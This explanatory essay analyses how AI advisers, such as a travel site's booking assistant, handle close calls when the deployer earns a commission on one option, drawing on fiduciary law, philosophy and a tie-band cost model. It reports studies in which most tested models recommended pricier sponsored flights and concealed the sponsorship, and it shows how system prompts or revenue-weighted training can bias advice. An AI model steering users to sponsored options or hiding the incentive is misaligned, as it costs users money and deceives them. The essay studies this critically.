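# How AI advisers should settle close calls when their deployer profits from one answer

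## The deployer, the user and the adviser between them

An AI adviser is a program that uses a large language model to answer requests for a recommendation, such as which flight to book, which fund to hold or which loan to take. Human travel agents and brokers have long earned more from some recommendations than from others, and so do many companies that now offer AI advisers. The familiar worry is that an adviser will send a client to a worse product for the sake of the fee. A less familiar problem arises when the options are about equally good for the client. The adviser still has to name one, and the company would like it to name the one that earns the company more. It is far from obvious what, if anything, the client loses when the adviser does so.

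### Three parties and two flights

Three parties have a hand in such an answer. The model developer is the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The deployer is the business that puts the adviser in front of people and decides what it is for. The user is the person who asks for advice and bears the result. (Anthropic calls the deployer the "operator". OpenAI calls it the "developer", which is awkward, since OpenAI's "developer" did not develop the model.)

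One company can be both model developer and deployer. OpenAI, for example, trains the model behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT. When a travel site builds its own assistant on an OpenAI model through the API, the interface for outside software, OpenAI is only the model developer and the travel site is the deployer. OpenAI did not show ads to API users when it began testing them, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, a launch report from DeepLearning.AI. The commercial interest in the assistant's answers is therefore mostly the travel site's. The deployer is sometimes responsible for the answers too. Air Canada eventually had to honour a refund policy that its customer chatbot had made up.

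A user asks the assistant on such a travel site for a flight to Lisbon on a certain Friday, and two flights fit. Flight A costs $480. Flight B costs $495 and lands forty minutes earlier. Whether the earlier arrival is worth $15 depends on the user, and the assistant knows too little about the user to say with confidence which flight is better, so the choice is a close call. Under an agreement with Flight B's airline, the site earns a $40 commission if the user books that flight. It earns nothing on Flight A, so Flight B is the sponsored option.

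The $40 commission is about 8% of the fare. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, set commissions of 1%, 10% and 20% in their experiments on a flight-booking assistant of this kind, so $40 is a middling figure. The site knows to the dollar what it stands to gain, while the user's stake is small and nobody is sure which option is better for them.

### How a deployer earns from an answer

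A commission is a share of a sale, so the deployer gets it only if the user buys. A referral fee pays for the introduction. For example, a lender might pay the deployer for each person who starts an application, even if no loan follows. Neither arrangement is new or unique to AI. Android Authority, a technology news site, discloses that it may earn a commission from its affiliate links.

Some deployers profit from a recommendation without any outside payer. A bank collects the management fee when its assistant suggests the bank's own fund, and a shop keeps a larger margin when its assistant suggests the house brand. This interest is easy to overlook because there is no sponsor or sponsorship contract to disclose, but for the user it works like a commission.

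Advertising is the remaining source, and the deployer's stake depends on how the advertiser pays. An advertiser who pays per view pays the same whatever the user goes on to choose. Payment per click gives the deployer a stake in the user's next step, and a system tuned to purchases gives it a stake in the purchase. OpenAI first charged by the thousand views but moved towards the other two methods within a few months. It added payment per click in May 2026, according to its *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026), having recently given advertisers tools to measure the purchases and sign-ups that follow an ad. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August, bidding per click and bidding optimised for outcomes made up the majority of campaigns. Ads sold on those terms give the deployer a stake much closer to the travel site's $40 than a banner does.

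### Advertising and shopping in chatbots in late 2026

ChatGPT has the larger advertising business of the two big general chatbots. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, for logged-in adults on the free tier and on Go, a cheap subscription. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company picks ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past interactions with ads, and keeps ads away from sensitive or regulated subjects such as health and politics. Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

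OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October the programme covered 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns since launch. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number of advertisers at 20,000 in late August. The figures may not be directly comparable, since OpenAI's counts everyone who has ever run a campaign, but the growth is clearly fast.

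Ad revenue per person is still small. OpenAI reported an annual rate of $1 billion at the end of August, with more than a billion people using ChatGPT each week. That is less than a dollar a year per weekly user, though many of those users see no ads. The travel site earns $40 from a single booking of Flight B. So on any one answer, the incentive is probably stronger for deployers that sell things.

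Google has gone further with ads in search than in its chatbot. It put ads into AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, on desktop in May 2025 and in eleven more countries by that December. It has since tested them in Search's chatbot-like AI Mode. The standalone Gemini app is next. Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, describes a vacancy at Google DeepMind for an engineering director to build ads into the app, using models that combine clues from several messages to detect when someone may be about to buy. The listing also requires that users be able to distinguish paid content. A year earlier, Google's head of ads had said there were no current plans for ads in Gemini. Google has not announced a launch date. Dosi (2026), in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*, links the project to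 the fact that AI searches earn less than traditional ones.

Gemini also reaches outside businesses through partner apps. Google had named 27 of them by September 2026, including the ticket seller SeatGeek, the rental site apartments.com and the credit bureau Experian, according to *Gemini gains 14 third-party apps including Experian and Adobe* (Rijo, 2026). Companies that sell things also run their own assistants. Expedia, Booking.com, Trip.com and Amazon had all introduced one by 2024. The example of the two flights represents this kind of deployer.

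### Where the deployer's interest can enter

A deployer that wants the user to choose Flight B can intervene at several points, and the user could notice some of these interventions much more easily than others.

**The list of options.** The site's software searches for flights and gives the model a list, and the model recommends from that list. The site can leave Flight A out, put Flight B at the top, or drop a column, such as baggage fees, in which Flight B looks bad. Even a scrupulous model would then recommend Flight B. The user sees none of this and could find out only by searching elsewhere. Partnerships can have a similar effect without any intent to steer the user. An assistant that looks for concert tickets through one connected seller will offer only what that seller stocks.

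The **system prompt** is the deployer's standing instructions, which the model receives before the conversation and the user normally does not see. The deployer uses it to set the model's role and can also use it to tell the model whom to favour. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, it cast the model as a booking assistant and encouraged, but did not order, it to put certain airlines first. One sentence is enough, and writing it takes the deployer almost no effort. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the experiments on other models, attributes the force of such a line to the privileged position that system prompts hold over what users type.

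The user learns of the instruction only if the model mentions it. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt to measure concealment, a second model graded the replies but also read the first model's private reasoning. When it found the sponsors named there, it recorded that the assistant had disclosed the sponsorship, even though the user never saw that reasoning. As a result, the measured rate of concealment was 3%, against roughly 96% in the original study.

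**Training.** Developers shape a model by scoring its answers and adjusting it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* raises the possibility that a company might tune a model to bring in advertising revenue, and asks how users could then trust it to put accuracy ahead of profit. It is a question about what could happen, and the center does not report a case. But a little arithmetic shows why it matters for close calls in particular. Suppose the travel site fine-tunes its model on this score:

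score = value to the user + *w* × revenue to the site

Flight B now beats Flight A whenever *w* × $40 is larger than the amount by which Flight A is better for the user. If *w* is 0.05, a dollar for the site counts one-twentieth as much as a dollar for the user, and the threshold is $2. If the model learned this score exactly, it would turn down a sponsored flight that left the user $500 or even $5 worse off. It would choose Flight B whenever the gap was below $2, but someone who tested it only on clear cases would conclude that it was honest.

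This point of entry leaves the least visible evidence, because there is no written instruction about sponsors that could leak. The deployer's own staff could miss the bias, and a site might even create it by accident if it rewards the model for "successful bookings" and measures success in revenue.

**The wording of the answer.** An assistant can describe both flights and still tip the choice through the order in which it presents them, a warm adjective, or a price given late or not at all. Wu and colleagues classify these moves using the philosopher Paul Grice's four maxims of cooperative conversation: say what you have grounds to believe, say as much as the listener needs, be relevant, and be clear. Praising Flight B with an unsupported claim breaks the first maxim, and leaving out its price breaks the second. In a close call, the assistant can tip the choice without breaking any maxim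 very badly. "Flight B gets you in before the evening rush" and "Flight A saves you $15" may both be true and relevant, and the assistant has to put one of them first. The user cannot compare the answer with the one the same model would have written without the commission.

**A separate advertising slot.** Here the deployer sells space next to the answer without changing the answer itself. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ChatGPT does this. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations, looks up ads that might match, and has a language model nominate candidates. Filters then check criteria such as relevance, policy and the advertiser's budget. An auction, rather than the model, decides placement and price. The ad appears below the reply with a short neutral introduction from another model.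 The whole process runs on services and code separate from those that produce the answer. OpenAI promises that ads do not influence answers.

Of the five, the slot is the easiest for the user to see. OpenAI labels the ads and lets users look up why a given one appeared. A labelled ad for Flight B beneath an even-handed comparison may still decide the user's choice, but the user at least knows that it comes from an advertiser. The slot may not stay this distinct. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced in September 2026 that the company was testing Sponsored Agents, where clicking an ad opens a conversation with a business-sponsored agent. In that conversation, the user is again consulting an adviser with a stake in the answer. The Next Web (2026) had warned in April that conversational ads could blur the line between paid and unpaid content more effectively than anything Google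 or Meta had tried.

### Worse, better, or too close to call

People who argue about sponsored recommendations often have different cases in mind. In one, the sponsored option is worse for the user. If Flight B cost $1,300, an assistant that recommended it would be betraying the user. In another, the sponsored option is better. If Flight B cost $400 and still landed earlier, the assistant should recommend it even though the deployer earns a commission, and avoiding it to look independent would cost the user $80. In a third, the call is close, and only then can anyone seriously propose that the deployer's profit should decide it.

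The cases are easy to separate on paper, but in practice the first two often get treated as the third, partly because the adviser can only estimate what a flight is worth to the user. Each of the hidden points of entry can bias that estimate. A deployer with $40 at stake has a reason to judge a slightly worse flight "about as good", and the adviser will then apply its rule for ties. A cruder method is to change the list of options. If the site removes a third flight that beats both A and B, the choice between A and B is a genuine close call, but the user has lost the best option.

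An onlooker also can't tell from a single answer which case applies. The user hears "I'd take Flight B" whether the assistant found the better flight, chose at random, or favored the flight that earns its deployer more.

The research also does not clearly separate close calls from cases where the sponsored option is worse for the user. Wu and colleagues describe their central test as a choice between two "equal" products, one affordable and the other expensive and sponsored, but the products are equal only if one ignores the price. In the version that Maier and colleagues ran, the sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other cost $500 to $700 on a comparable schedule, so a user who followed the sponsored recommendation lost at least $500. Results from this test carry over to close calls in only one direction. A model that recommends the sponsored flight when it costs the user an extra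 $500 will very likely do so when the difference is $15, and 18 of the 23 models that Wu and colleagues tested recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. If a model refuses at $500, it may give no weight to the sponsor's revenue, or it may give it a small weight that changes its recommendation only when the two flights are nearly equal.

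## What makes a call close, and what breaking the tie costs the user

Two flights can be "nearly equal" for different reasons, and what the user stands to lose depends on the reason. The flights may be worth the same to the user. One may be better, but by less than the adviser can measure. They may be so different in character that neither is better, but they aren't equal either. Or the adviser may have failed to ask the question that would have settled the choice.

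### Equal, or too close to measure

Exact ties are simple and, in travel, fairly rare. Suppose two resellers offer the same seat on the same flight, with the same fare and refund terms. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called what people do here "picking" in their 1977 essay "Picking and Choosing". A person picks when she is indifferent between the options and takes one anyway, as a shopper does with identical soup cans, whereas she chooses when her preferences determine which one she takes. Sunstein remarks in *Picking vs. Choosing* that picking is common and easier than choosing.

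On the travel site, however, two parties have a stake in the decision. If one reseller pays the site $40, the site prefers that reseller's ticket even though the user is indifferent. *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making* (Stone, 2014) lists picking, randomizing, deferring and judging as ways to proceed when reasons don't single out an option. A user who says "just tell me which one" has deferred to the site, which can then choose for its own reasons. If the tickets are truly equal, this costs the user no money.

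Flights A and B are probably not equal for any particular user, so it would be a mistake to treat a difference within the margin of error as no difference. Say the adviser's best estimate is that Flight A is $10 better, with a standard error of $50. If the error is normally distributed, there is about a 58% chance that Flight A is better. That is weak evidence, but an adviser that ignores it and recommends Flight B still costs the user $10 on average.

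### Options that differ in kind

Better information would settle which flight is cheaper all told. It may not settle whether to spend a week in Lisbon or in Barcelona. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Hard Choices*, argues that in many such cases the person is missing no facts, and the trouble lies in how the options relate to each other. Her main tool is the small-improvement argument:

1. Lisbon is neither better nor worse than Barcelona for this user.
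2. Lisbon with $20 off the hotel is better than Lisbon without it.
3. Lisbon with $20 off is still not better than Barcelona.
4. If the two cities were equally good, Barcelona could stand in for Lisbon in step 2, and the discounted Lisbon would have to be better than Barcelona. Step 3 denies that, so the cities are not equally good.

Every step of the argument has to concern the same thing, such as how good a holiday this would be for the user. Otherwise, the discount brings in a new consideration halfway through. The argument is older than Chang's name for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Incommensurable Values* traces a version about preferences to the 1950s and gives Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist.

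Chang concludes that the options are "on a par", meaning that they differ in value, unlike equal options, but neither is better.

Other philosophers accept the intuitions but reject the conclusion. Some think that one city is better and the user doesn't know it. Others, following John Broome, think that "better" is a vague word, like "bald", and that it is indeterminate which of the ordinary relations holds. Chang answers the first group with the example of someone who has just tasted a lemon sorbet and an apple pie. That person is the authority on which tastes better to her now. She may find that neither does, and adding cream to the pie may not change that. The argument is convincing for desserts but less so for holidays, since nobody has the same authority over how much they will enjoy a city they have never seen. Chang also claims that, even without such authority, people can be certain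 enough for practical purposes that neither option is better.

If a call is close only because the user lacks information, an adviser can help by supplying more facts. If the options are on a par, Chang thinks the user can commit to one by putting her will behind some feature of it, which gives her a new reason to choose it. She can also rationally drift into an option without committing to it. Chang allows that even buying a toaster oven can work this way. An adviser cannot commit on the user's behalf, so when it names a winner it invites her to drift. Few users would mind this when booking a weekend flight, but they have more reason to mind when choosing a mortgage or a pension. Ullmann-Margalit argued in *Opting* that ordinary decision theory suits medium-sized decisions, and that very small and very large ones need separate treatment.

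A language model may not recognize when two options can't be compared. Developers commonly train models on comparisons in which a person must say which of two answers is better. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that this format leaves no room for "I can't compare them". According to *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), records of what people chose don't solve the problem, because they rarely distinguish incommensurable options from equal or uncertain ones. Someone who went to Lisbon may have preferred it, or may just have had to go somewhere. That paper also holds that AI agents never identify incommensurable options, which seems too strong for chatbots that readily write "it depends what you enjoy". The more likely failure is that a model reports a small preference where none exists.

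A system that recognises incomparable options still has to act. *The Specification Trap* (2025) lists three ways to do so: weigh the values implicitly, break the tie arbitrarily, or defer to a person. The paper argues that deferring on every decision does not scale. This is a fair concern for autonomous systems, but much less of a concern for an adviser already in conversation with the user.

Close calls can also add up. On Chang's account, pie with cream can be on a par with sorbet, and sorbet with plain pie, even though pie with cream is better than plain pie. So a person who makes a series of swaps, each between options on a par, can end up with something worse than she started with. Small measurable differences can add up in the same way. Suppose the site treats any gap under $40 as a tie. It moves the user from Flight A to a sponsored flight that is $35 worse, and then, when she asks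 what else there is, to another that is $35 worse again. She is now $70 worse off, although the site counted each step as a tie. The site can prevent this by comparing each new flight with the best one found so far.

### Ties that a question would break

Many close calls exist only because the adviser knows too little about the user. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of AI agents, includes travel-booking tasks in which the agent must draw out the user's preferences in conversation. Exactly one option in each pool satisfies all of those preferences, so an agent that sees a tie hasn't asked about them. The tasks build on *UserBench* (2025), another test of AI agents. In one of its case studies, Claude 4 Sonnet asked step by step and found a suitable flight. In another, DeepSeek-V3 selected options before it had narrowed down what the user wanted. Each case study is a single conversation, and both models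 are now old.

*Beyond expert users* (2026) offers broader evidence, from shopping. It tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All scored highly when given the user's full preferences at the start, but none did as well when it had to learn them through conversation. The gap may have narrowed with newer models. But part of the difficulty is that users often form their preferences only as they learn what is on offer. A user may be unable to answer "How much is forty minutes worth to you?" but able to answer "Do you have to be anywhere that evening?"

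Asking the user can be worth more than the estimated gap between the options. Suppose that, as far as the adviser knows, the user is equally likely to value Flight B's earlier arrival at nothing or at $40. Flight B costs $15 more, so it is either $15 worse or $25 better. On average it is $5 better, which looks like a close call. If the adviser asks, it can book Flight A for the users who don't care about the time and save each of them $15. They are half of all users, so asking is worth $7.50 on average, less the bother of answering.

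### The cost of a tie band

Once the adviser has asked what it reasonably can, it must decide what to do when the estimated difference between the answers is close to zero. The tie band is the range of estimated differences that it treats as a tie, and the tie-breaking rule picks the answer inside the band. A short calculation can show what the user loses from each.

Let *y* be the adviser's best estimate, in dollars, of how much better the unsponsored Flight A is for the user than the sponsored Flight B. A negative *y* favours Flight B. "Best" means that the estimate is right on average, so across all the cases where the adviser puts the gap at $10, the true gap averages $10. Suppose that across many requests *y* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *v*. A mean of 0 means that sponsored flights are, on average, neither better nor worse than the others.

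The band runs from −*d* to *d*, and the site gives every tie to the sponsored flight. Compare this with an adviser that always follows its estimate, however faint. When *y* lies between −*d* and 0, both advisers recommend the sponsored flight. They also agree whenever *y* is outside the band. They differ only when *y* lies between 0 and *d*, and then the user gives up *y* dollars. The average loss per decision is therefore each possible *y* in that range, weighted by how often it occurs:

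average loss = ∫₀ᵈ *y* × (1 / (*v*√(2π))) × exp(−*y*² / 2*v*²) d*y*

The integral is easy, because *y* exp(−*y*²/2*v*²) is the derivative of −*v*² exp(−*y*²/2*v*²). Putting in the limits gives

average loss = (*v* / √(2π)) × (1 − exp(−*d*² / 2*v*²))

We set *v* = $90, so the estimated gap is under $90 in about two-thirds of requests. In the last column of the table, we assume that the site earns its $40 on every sponsored booking and that every user books what the adviser recommends.

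| Band on either side of zero (*d*) | Decisions inside the band | Average loss per decision | Users' loss over a million decisions | Site's extra commission over a million decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 2% | under 1 cent | $8,900 | $355,000 |
| $20 | 18% | $0.88 | $0.9 million | $3.5 million |
| $40 | 34% | $3.38 | $3.4 million | $6.9 million |
| $80 | 63% | $11.72 | $11.7 million | $12.5 million |
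| $120 | 82% | $21.14 | $21.1 million | $16.4 million |
| no limit | 100% | $35.90 | $35.9 million | $20.0 million |

A $40 band thus costs users an average of about $3.40 per decision, and a $120 band about $21. With the $40 band, about 17 users in 100 get a flight that the adviser had ranked lower and lose roughly $20 each, while the other 83 lose nothing.

The $2 row corresponds to the fine-tuned model with the $2 threshold. Its users lose less than a cent per decision, and the site still collects $355,000 over a million decisions. A very narrow band costs users almost nothing, which is why the practice can look harmless.

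Doubling the band from $20 to $40 nearly quadruples the user's loss. About twice as many decisions count as ties, and each one settled in the sponsor's favor costs the user about twice as much on average, because the gap can now be as large as $40. So for narrow bands the loss is close to *d*² / (2*v*√(2π)), which grows with the square of the width. Growth slows for wider bands because large gaps are rarer. The upper limit is *v*/√(2π), here $35.90, which is the cost of recommending the sponsored flight every time.

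At the edge of a $40 band, the user loses $40 and the site gains $40. Each decision that widening the band adds costs the user more than the site gains. With a $120 band, users lose $21.1 million in total, while the site earns an extra $16.4 million.

### Would a coin toss be cheaper?

Tossing a coin inside the band, which a site might do to look fair, would save its users nothing. When *y* is between 0 and *d*, the coin lands on the worse, sponsored flight half the time, so the user loses half as much as before. But when *y* is between −*d* and 0, the coin lands on the worse, unsponsored flight half the time, whereas before the user lost nothing. The distribution is symmetric, so the two halves add up to the old loss of $3.38 with a $40 band and $21.14 with a $120 band. Under these assumptions, the loss comes from the adviser ignoring its estimate, whether it favours the sponsor or tosses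 a coin.

Language models are also bad at breaking ties at random. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), the models' bias towards an option's position on the menu showed up mainly when the two options were close in value, which is when a tie-breaking rule would apply. The size of this bias varies a great deal between models. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), four models chose which of two attributes to improve in a future update, then chose again with the order swapped. The swap hardly affected the choices of GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemma 4 31B, but for Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B it changed the winner in nearly half of the decisive pairs. With a model like these last two, a site could probably get the sponsored flight recommended in many ties just by listing it in the favoured position, without any instruction about sponsors. A site that wants to break ties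 at random should have ordinary software draw a random number.

### When the loss grows

Breaking ties by coin toss and breaking them in the sponsor's favor cost the user the same only if sponsored flights are no worse on average. They may be worse, because an airline whose flights sell well on their merits has less need to pay for placement, and an airline that does pay may recover the commission through the fare. Suppose sponsored flights are on average $30 worse for users, with everything else unchanged. With a $40 band, favoring the sponsor costs $3.52 per decision and a coin toss costs $3.21. With a $120 band, the figures are $26.34 and $20.85. Favoring the sponsor does more damage in a wide band because it overrides more of the evidence that the sponsor's flights are worse.

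Biased estimates are more dangerous because they harm the user even without a tie-breaking rule. If the adviser's estimates are biased by $40 towards the sponsored flight, it recommends that flight whenever the true *y* is below $40. The user loses $3.38 on average, the same as with an honest adviser and a $40 band, although this site could truthfully say that it never breaks ties in its own favour. Adding a $40 band raises the loss to $11.72. A coin toss inside the band would halve that to $5.86, but would not remove the bias.

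Such a bias can arise without anyone intending it. Suppose the site compares the best-looking of three sponsored flights with a single unsponsored one. *Optimizer's curse* reproduces an example by the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard error of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. If the standard error for each flight is $50, the best-looking sponsored flight seems about $42 better than it is, on average, even when every individual estimate is unbiased. A careful adviser would lower its estimate for that flight to correct for this. A site that gains from the error has little reason to check, and human advisers who are paid for one answer tend to interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour.

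The site has the same incentive to widen the band, since its commission in the table rises with every widening, so it matters who sets the width. A fixed limit of $40 would still not be enough, because the site can also get more ties by finding out less about the user, which leaves the adviser with estimates closer to zero. If skipping a few questions halves *v* from $90 to $45, the share of decisions inside the $40 band rises from 34% to 63%, and the loss from tie-breaking rises from $3.38 to $5.86. Users also lose the benefit of better estimates. An adviser that follows its estimate gains the user *v*/√(2π) per decision compared with always booking the sponsored flight, and halving *v* cuts that gain from $35.90 to $17.95. This $17.95 reduction is about five times the $3.38 that the $40 band cost the user before the questions were skipped.

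## What the duty of loyalty asks of human advisers

A fiduciary is someone trusted to look after another person's property or affairs, such as a trustee, a lawyer or an investment adviser. Fiduciaries owe their clients a duty of loyalty, which means they must serve the client's interest. Lawyers disagree about how far this duty allows fiduciaries to benefit themselves, and the disagreement becomes clear when two options are equally good for the client.

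### Sole interest or best interest

The strict reading comes from the law of trusts, in which a trustee holds property for the benefit of someone else, the beneficiary. *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (Langbein, 2005) describes the sole-interest rule, which requires the trustee to run the trust "solely in the interest of the beneficiary". If the trustee also stands to gain from a transaction, the beneficiary can have a court cancel it. The court will not ask whether the price was fair or whether the beneficiary came out ahead, so lawyers call this the "no further inquiry" rule. An Ohio court explained in 1875 that judges strike down such deals "not because there is fraud, but because there may be fraud".

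The rule sometimes makes people give up their profits even when they helped their clients. In *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), a family trust's solicitor and one of its beneficiaries bought shares in a company that the trust partly owned, then reorganised the company. They made money for themselves and for the trust. The House of Lords still made them give up their own profit, with an allowance for their work.

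Langbein thinks such results show the rule is wrong, and proposes a best-interest rule instead. A court would still presume that a trustee with something to gain had acted against the beneficiary's best interest, but the trustee could rebut this by proving that the transaction was prudent and in the beneficiary's best interest. The test would be what a prudent trustee in the same position would have thought, so an honest but foolish belief would not be a defence.

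Part of his case is that courts settled on the strict rule about two centuries ago, when they were poor at establishing facts and a trustee could easily hide wrongdoing. Procedure and record-keeping have since improved. Most trustees of sizable trusts are now paid professionals, and legislatures let them deposit trust money with their own bank or invest it in their own mutual funds. He also points out that conflicts of interest are common outside trusts. A dentist who recommends a $1,000 gold crown will profit from fitting it, but it isn't obvious that patients would be better off if no one could both diagnose and treat them.

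Langbein calls his change "quite a modest fix", but *Fiduciary Law and Equity* argues that courts designed the law on trustees' loyalty to deter, so softening the standard would alter the law's structure. Melanie Leslie's reply to Langbein, *In Defense of the No Further Inquiry Rule* (2005), stresses that beneficiaries are badly placed to watch a trustee, who also controls most of the evidence. She argues that the strict rule burdens an honest trustee fairly little, since the trustee can ask for consent or a court's approval first. A commentary on JD Supra objects that the looser standard is already spreading. It cites the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law for US states, under which an agent who acts carefully in the principal's best interest is not liable merely because the agent also benefits.

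The point about evidence is the strongest of these replies when the options are close. If each estimate has a standard error of $50, no court could detect a $40 lean towards the sponsor in a single booking, though it might show up over thousands. An AI adviser's deployer can keep a complete record of those bookings, better than any trustee's files, which supports Langbein's argument. But the deployer holds that record, not the user, which is Leslie's complaint about trustees.

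### The two rules applied to the two flights

Suppose a human agent is booking the flight to Lisbon and Flight B's airline pays her the $40. If Flight B costs $1,300, she breaks both rules by recommending it. If Flight B is clearly the better flight, she should recommend it under either rule, although she may have to give up the $40 under the sole-interest rule. The rules differ on what she should recommend only when the flights are equally good. Under the sole-interest rule, her commission can't count as a reason, so she must choose on some other ground or ask the client. She may choose Flight B for the money under the best-interest rule, because it serves the client as well as any other flight.

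That reading takes "best" to mean that nothing is better. It also depends on what the agent can prove, since Langbein puts the burden on her. She can easily prove a tie when two resellers offer the same seat at the same price on the same terms, but proving one is harder in a close call. If her best estimate is that the two flights are equally good, there is about a 50% chance that Flight B is actually better, and the side with the burden of proof loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. She would answer that a prudent agent could reasonably have recommended either flight. A court that accepted this would in effect grant her a tie band, and would have to decide how wide it is.

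The usual remedy under the strict rule suggests a way around the problem. If the agent must pass the $40 on to the client, Flight B costs the client $455, which is $25 less than Flight A, and it lands forty minutes earlier. The call is no longer close, and the agent can recommend Flight B purely in the client's interest.

Suppose that two agents both recommend Flight B in a true tie, one because a coin came up heads and the other because of the $40. Galoob and Leib argue in *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out* that loyalty depends partly on how a fiduciary deliberates and how that deliberation connects with what she does. On their view, the agent who looked to the $40 may have been disloyal even though her client lost nothing. Considering power instead of motive can lead to a similar conclusion, because a client whose agent is free to profit from ties depends on the agent's goodwill in deciding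 what counts as a tie.

### Investment advisers: disclosure and consent

US law on investment advice mostly lets advisers keep their conflicts of interest if clients know about them. The leading case is *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963). The bureau sold an investment newsletter. It bought shares shortly before recommending them to subscribers and sold them after the price rose. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued to make it disclose these trades. The Supreme Court sided with the SEC and held that it did not have to prove that the bureau had meant to harm its subscribers or had harmed them. So an adviser who conceals a stake can't defend itself by showing that its recommendation was as good as any other.

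The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) builds on that case. An adviser has a duty of care, which includes giving advice in the client's best interest, and a duty of loyalty, under which it must not place its own interest ahead of the client's. The draft had said that an adviser must "put its client's interest first", but an industry group objected that this was a different standard, and the SEC went back to its older wording. The change matters less for ties than it might seem, because an adviser that puts the client's interest first can still use its own interest to choose between options that are equally good for the client.

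The duty of loyalty also requires an adviser to eliminate its conflicts or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. According to the SEC, an adviser with an actual conflict can't simply disclose that it "may" have one. It also can't rely on consent if it knows, or should know, that the client did not understand the conflict. When a conflict is too complex to explain to an ordinary client, the adviser has to eliminate it or reduce it enough to explain it. Even with valid consent, the adviser must still give advice in the client's best interest.

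The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law that the SEC quotes, sets a stricter default. Unless the client consents, an agent may not use her position to benefit herself or a third party, even if the client loses nothing. The client can consent in advance to a type of transaction, provided that the agent acts in good faith, discloses the material facts and deals fairly. Under these principles, an agent may settle a tie in her own favor only if the client has agreed to it. Telling the client "When two flights suit you equally well, I recommend the one that pays me" would come fairly close to asking for that agreement, but the familiar "we may earn a commission" would not.

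### Brokers: what "ahead of" permits

Brokers, who typically earn a commission on each trade, must follow a separate rule called Regulation Best Interest. The SEC adopted it in 2019, and brokers have had to comply since June 2020. When making a recommendation, a broker must act in the customer's best interest and must not place its own interest "ahead of the interest of the retail customer".

Consumer groups and others had asked the SEC to require that brokers make recommendations "without regard to" their own interests. They warned that the "ahead of" wording would let a broker serve its own interests as long as it did not place them above the customer's. In the release adopting the rule, the SEC denied that it meant to set a weaker standard. It feared that people would read "without regard to" as requiring recommendations to be free of conflicts, which would leave customers with less choice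 and higher costs. The Department of Labor had used the same phrase in a rule that a federal appeals court struck down in 2018.

The two phrases may well have the same effect for most recommendations, but they differ at a tie, and there the critics seem right about the wording. A broker who lets the commission settle a tie has had regard to it, but has not placed it ahead of anything the customer wanted.

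Under the SEC's 2018 proposal for *Regulation Best Interest*, a broker could recommend whichever of two products paid the broker more if both were in the customer's best interest and there was "no material difference between them" from the customer's perspective. The final release quotes this passage in a footnote. Read literally, the passage lets the broker choose between such products based on pay.

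But under the same proposal, a broker would also breach its duty by recommending something in order to maximise its own pay, or if self-interest was the "predominant" motive. In a true tie, it is hard to see what other motive a broker would have for always choosing the product that pays it more. So the proposal seemed to allow that choice while forbidding the reason for it. The SEC removed the language about predominant motives from the final release after commenters complained that it brought intent into a rule that does not require proof of intent.

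Under the objective test that remains, the broker must have had a reasonable basis to believe that the recommendation was in the customer's best interest and did not put the broker's interest ahead of the customer's. A broker that favours itself in a genuine tie can probably pass. But it is safer to treat the explicit permission as the SEC's view in 2018 than as settled law.

The proposal limited this by ruling out recommendations of the more expensive of two otherwise identical securities, even with disclosure. By analogy, if the same seat on the same plane cost $480 from one reseller and $485 from another that paid a commission, the agent would have to recommend the cheaper one. Flight B costs $15 more than Flight A but lands earlier, so the agent could argue that the difference is immaterial overall. The passage on ties gives no numerical threshold for "material".

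Ordinary investors may expect more than the rule requires. The SEC cites focus groups in which participants thought a professional acting in their best interest would not take higher pay for selling one product over a similar, cheaper one (the equivalent of Flight A).

### How brokers and advisers should reach a tie

The SEC's April 2023 *Staff Bulletin* on care obligations deals more fully with how brokers and investment advisers should compare options before calling a tie than with ties themselves. It sets out the staff's views and has no legal force.

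The staff want professionals to compare reasonably available alternatives early on, rather than after deciding what to recommend. The comparison should include total costs, such as exit charges and taxes, although professionals need not recommend the cheapest product. A firm that sells only a few products should still recommend none of them if none is in the customer's best interest. A professional who can't get enough information about the customer should generally wait for it before making a recommendation. A travel site that skipped questions so that more options would seem equally good would fall well short of this standard.

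The bulletin also says records of the comparison are particularly important where there is a conflict of interest. Firms don't have to keep them, but may struggle to show compliance without them.

Some SEC enforcement cases concern products that an investor might regard as almost interchangeable. In one case that SEC staff cite, O.N. Investment Management bought its clients money market funds that generally brought the firm or an affiliate a share of the revenue, without considering cheaper ones that were readily available. In the 2022 settlement, the SEC treated this failure as a breach of the duty of care. It did not need to decide how the firm should choose between two equally good funds, because the firm had never checked whether the funds were equally good.

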